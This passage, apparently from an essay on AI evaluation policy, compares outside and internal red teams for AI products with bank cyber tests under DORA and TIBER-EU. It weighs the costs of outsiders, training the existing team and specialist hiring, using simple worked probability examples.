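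The outside company doesn't write its list independently, either. The firm decides which of its activities the test should cover, subject to the regulator's approval. The few employees who know about the test are consulted while the company gathers intelligence, and they comment on a draft. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) requires a company that supplies both the intelligence and the testers to keep the two teams separate, and bars the testers from unduly influencing the intelligence report before they receive it. An AI developer could use a similar separation to keep its own staff from influencing an outsider's first list.

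AI evaluators could also copy how the bank tests use insiders, who contribute a great deal of knowledge, but mostly after the outsiders have searched for themselves. Testers who get stuck can ask for a "leg-up", such as a password or a connection to the internal network. The firm's defenders learn of the test only after the attack is over. They then replay the attack with the testers and can explore others the testers didn't have time to try.

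There is no good evidence yet on whether DORA's mix of testers works. The detailed rules date from 2025, and a firm that tests every three years won't reach its third test until six years after its first. Figures from a different exercise, an ECB test, suggest that a regulator's attention can change what banks do, whoever does the testing. Cyprus Mail's *ECB cyber test sparks major shift in bank defences* (2026) reports that, after the test, a group of banks raised cybersecurity spending by an average of 81 percent and cut payments to outside suppliers by about half. These figures don't compare inside testers with outside ones.

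Regulators will eventually be able to compare internal and outside testers, because firms must report when they use their own. Significant banks always use outsiders, though, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of the testers with that of the bank's size. Comparing a firm's internal tests with its own outside ones would avoid that problem, but the firm should have fixed some weaknesses between the tests.

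### What outsiders cost

Outsiders may leak secrets. Under DORA's detailed rules, firms must assess the risk of giving outside testers sensitive information. In its guidance on hiring testers, the ECB says they shouldn't use what they learn for other clients, and recommends a code name for the bank while a testing company prepares its bid, since people in cybersecurity often know one another. AI developers have similar worries about unreleased models. Ahmad and colleagues suggest internal red teams where legal problems or trade secrets make outside ones impractical. Brundage and colleagues would let a few members of an audit team see the most sensitive material at the company's offices, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Limiting access this way protects secrets better, but it also means fewer people look for threats where outsiders have looked least.

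Outsiders also need time to learn the system. If someone on an eight-week contract spends six weeks learning the product, they have two weeks left to search for threats. On a second contract, the same person might have nearly all eight. The ECB strongly recommends hiring a different company for every test, because a new one may bring other methods and a fresh outlook. But each newcomer has to learn the system again, as new audit partners probably do.

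A full bank test can take about a year even with experienced people, and most of that time would be the same with internal testers. Under DORA's detailed rules, a firm has up to six months to settle what the test will cover. Gathering intelligence typically takes about four weeks, the attack lasts at least 12, and the replay can come up to ten weeks later. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) gives cost and resources as the reason for testing no more often than about every three years.

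An AI developer may have replaced its model several times by then. Brundage and colleagues warn that some of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want each conclusion to lapse when the assumptions behind it no longer hold. If outsiders test earlier, their findings about an early version of the model may be useless once the company has added safeguards or new abilities, according to Ahmad and colleagues. The threats most worth an outsider's time are therefore those likely to survive the next update, such as the ways people come to depend on the product.

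Experience requirements can reduce the benefit of hiring outsiders. For a bank test, the leader of an outside red team needs at least five years' experience in red teaming, and at least two other members need two years each. Together, the team's members must also have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. These are sensible precautions when a mistake could crash a bank's payment system, but they favor people from the same profession as the bank's own testers, much as security clearances favor people who have already worked for the government. AI evaluators can often work on a separate copy of a model, where a beginner can do less damage, so a developer can more safely include a lawyer or a teacher who has never tested software.

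An outsider may also raise more false alarms. In the hiring example, the lawyer would add 1.8 real threats on average, compared with 1.28 for another insider. Suppose the lawyer also lists 20 imaginary threats and the other insider lists five, and each takes two days to rule out. The lawyer would find about half a real threat more but take up 30 more days of staff time. That is worthwhile if a missed threat could kill someone, but not if it would cause minor embarrassment. The figures are invented because nobody seems to have measured how many imaginary threats outsiders and insiders list.

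Outsiders who don't know about a product's safeguards will probably raise more false alarms. Talking to an insider first would remove many of them, but the insider might also talk the outsider out of a real threat. It is safer to record each suspected threat before discussing it, then add the insider's objection to the record.

### Spending the money on the existing team

The same money might pay for training, which can improve everyone on the team at once. In the example with one employee, a course would have to cut the chance of missing the two legal threats from 100 percent to 10 percent to do as well as hiring the lawyer. But suppose the company already has two such employees. Adding the lawyer would leave 11.6 percent of the threats undiscovered. If a course taught each employee to spot the legal threats, so that each still missed them 60 percent of the time, the two would miss:

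(8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.6²) / 10 = 10.4%

The course would then be the better choice, provided the two employees still searched separately and didn't learn to overlook the same cases. Its advantage would grow with the size of the team. In the railway signalling experiment, short courses shaped which faults students found, which is some evidence for training. But somebody has to know about a threat before anyone can teach a course on it. The organization may need to bring in an outsider once to discover the gap, and can then spread the knowledge more cheaply through training than through further hiring.

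Before hiring outside red teamers, an evaluation team can check its list of threats against published catalogs of AI risks. Ziosi and colleagues mention a growing number of these catalogs, including some devoted to chatbots, mental health or faked images. Reading one takes little effort, and a threat that already appears there is a poor reason to hire an outsider. The team can also ask an AI model which threats are missing from the list, though its suggestions may resemble what other companies get from the same model. Both steps leave the outsiders free to look for less obvious dangers.

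Extra time helps more if employees use it to search differently, such as by reading complaints or watching customers use the product, than if they repeat the same search, which would never find the two legal threats. Better instructions take even fewer resources. Before deciding whether to hire, a manager can tell the current team to spend one day a week on threats outside the official list and review what they find.

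If a gap in the team's expertise is likely to last, a permanent specialist may be better than a temporary one from outside. A company whose chatbot will answer legal questions for years could employ a lawyer. The lawyer would need to learn the product only once, could see confidential plans, and would be there when engineers made decisions instead of arriving just before a release. The lawyer could also check months later whether a fix still worked. An employed lawyer would gradually lose some distance from colleagues and would depend on the company for a salary, but would still know more about courts than they did.

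When permanent testers also have other duties, testing can leave those duties understaffed. DORA's detailed rules require firms to ensure that using internal testers doesn't weaken their ordinary defenses or take too many people away from technical work. An AI company that borrows its monitoring staff for a month of red teaming may find new weaknesses while overlooking an attack in progress. Hiring former auditors carries another risk, because an auditor who hopes for a job may go easy on a future employer. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period when people move between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction.

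A company doesn't have to choose between one long contract and none. Writing a first list of threats takes far less time than learning to attack a system, so it could pay several people from different fields for a few days each. Suppose each of five people has only a 20 percent chance of thinking of a particular threat that the staff always miss. If they work separately and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one thinks of it is:

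1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

That is better than the lawyer's 50 percent. The company could then hire a specialist for whichever gap mattered most. If all five people came from the same profession, though, their chances would probably not be independent, and the fifth list might add almost nothing to the first.
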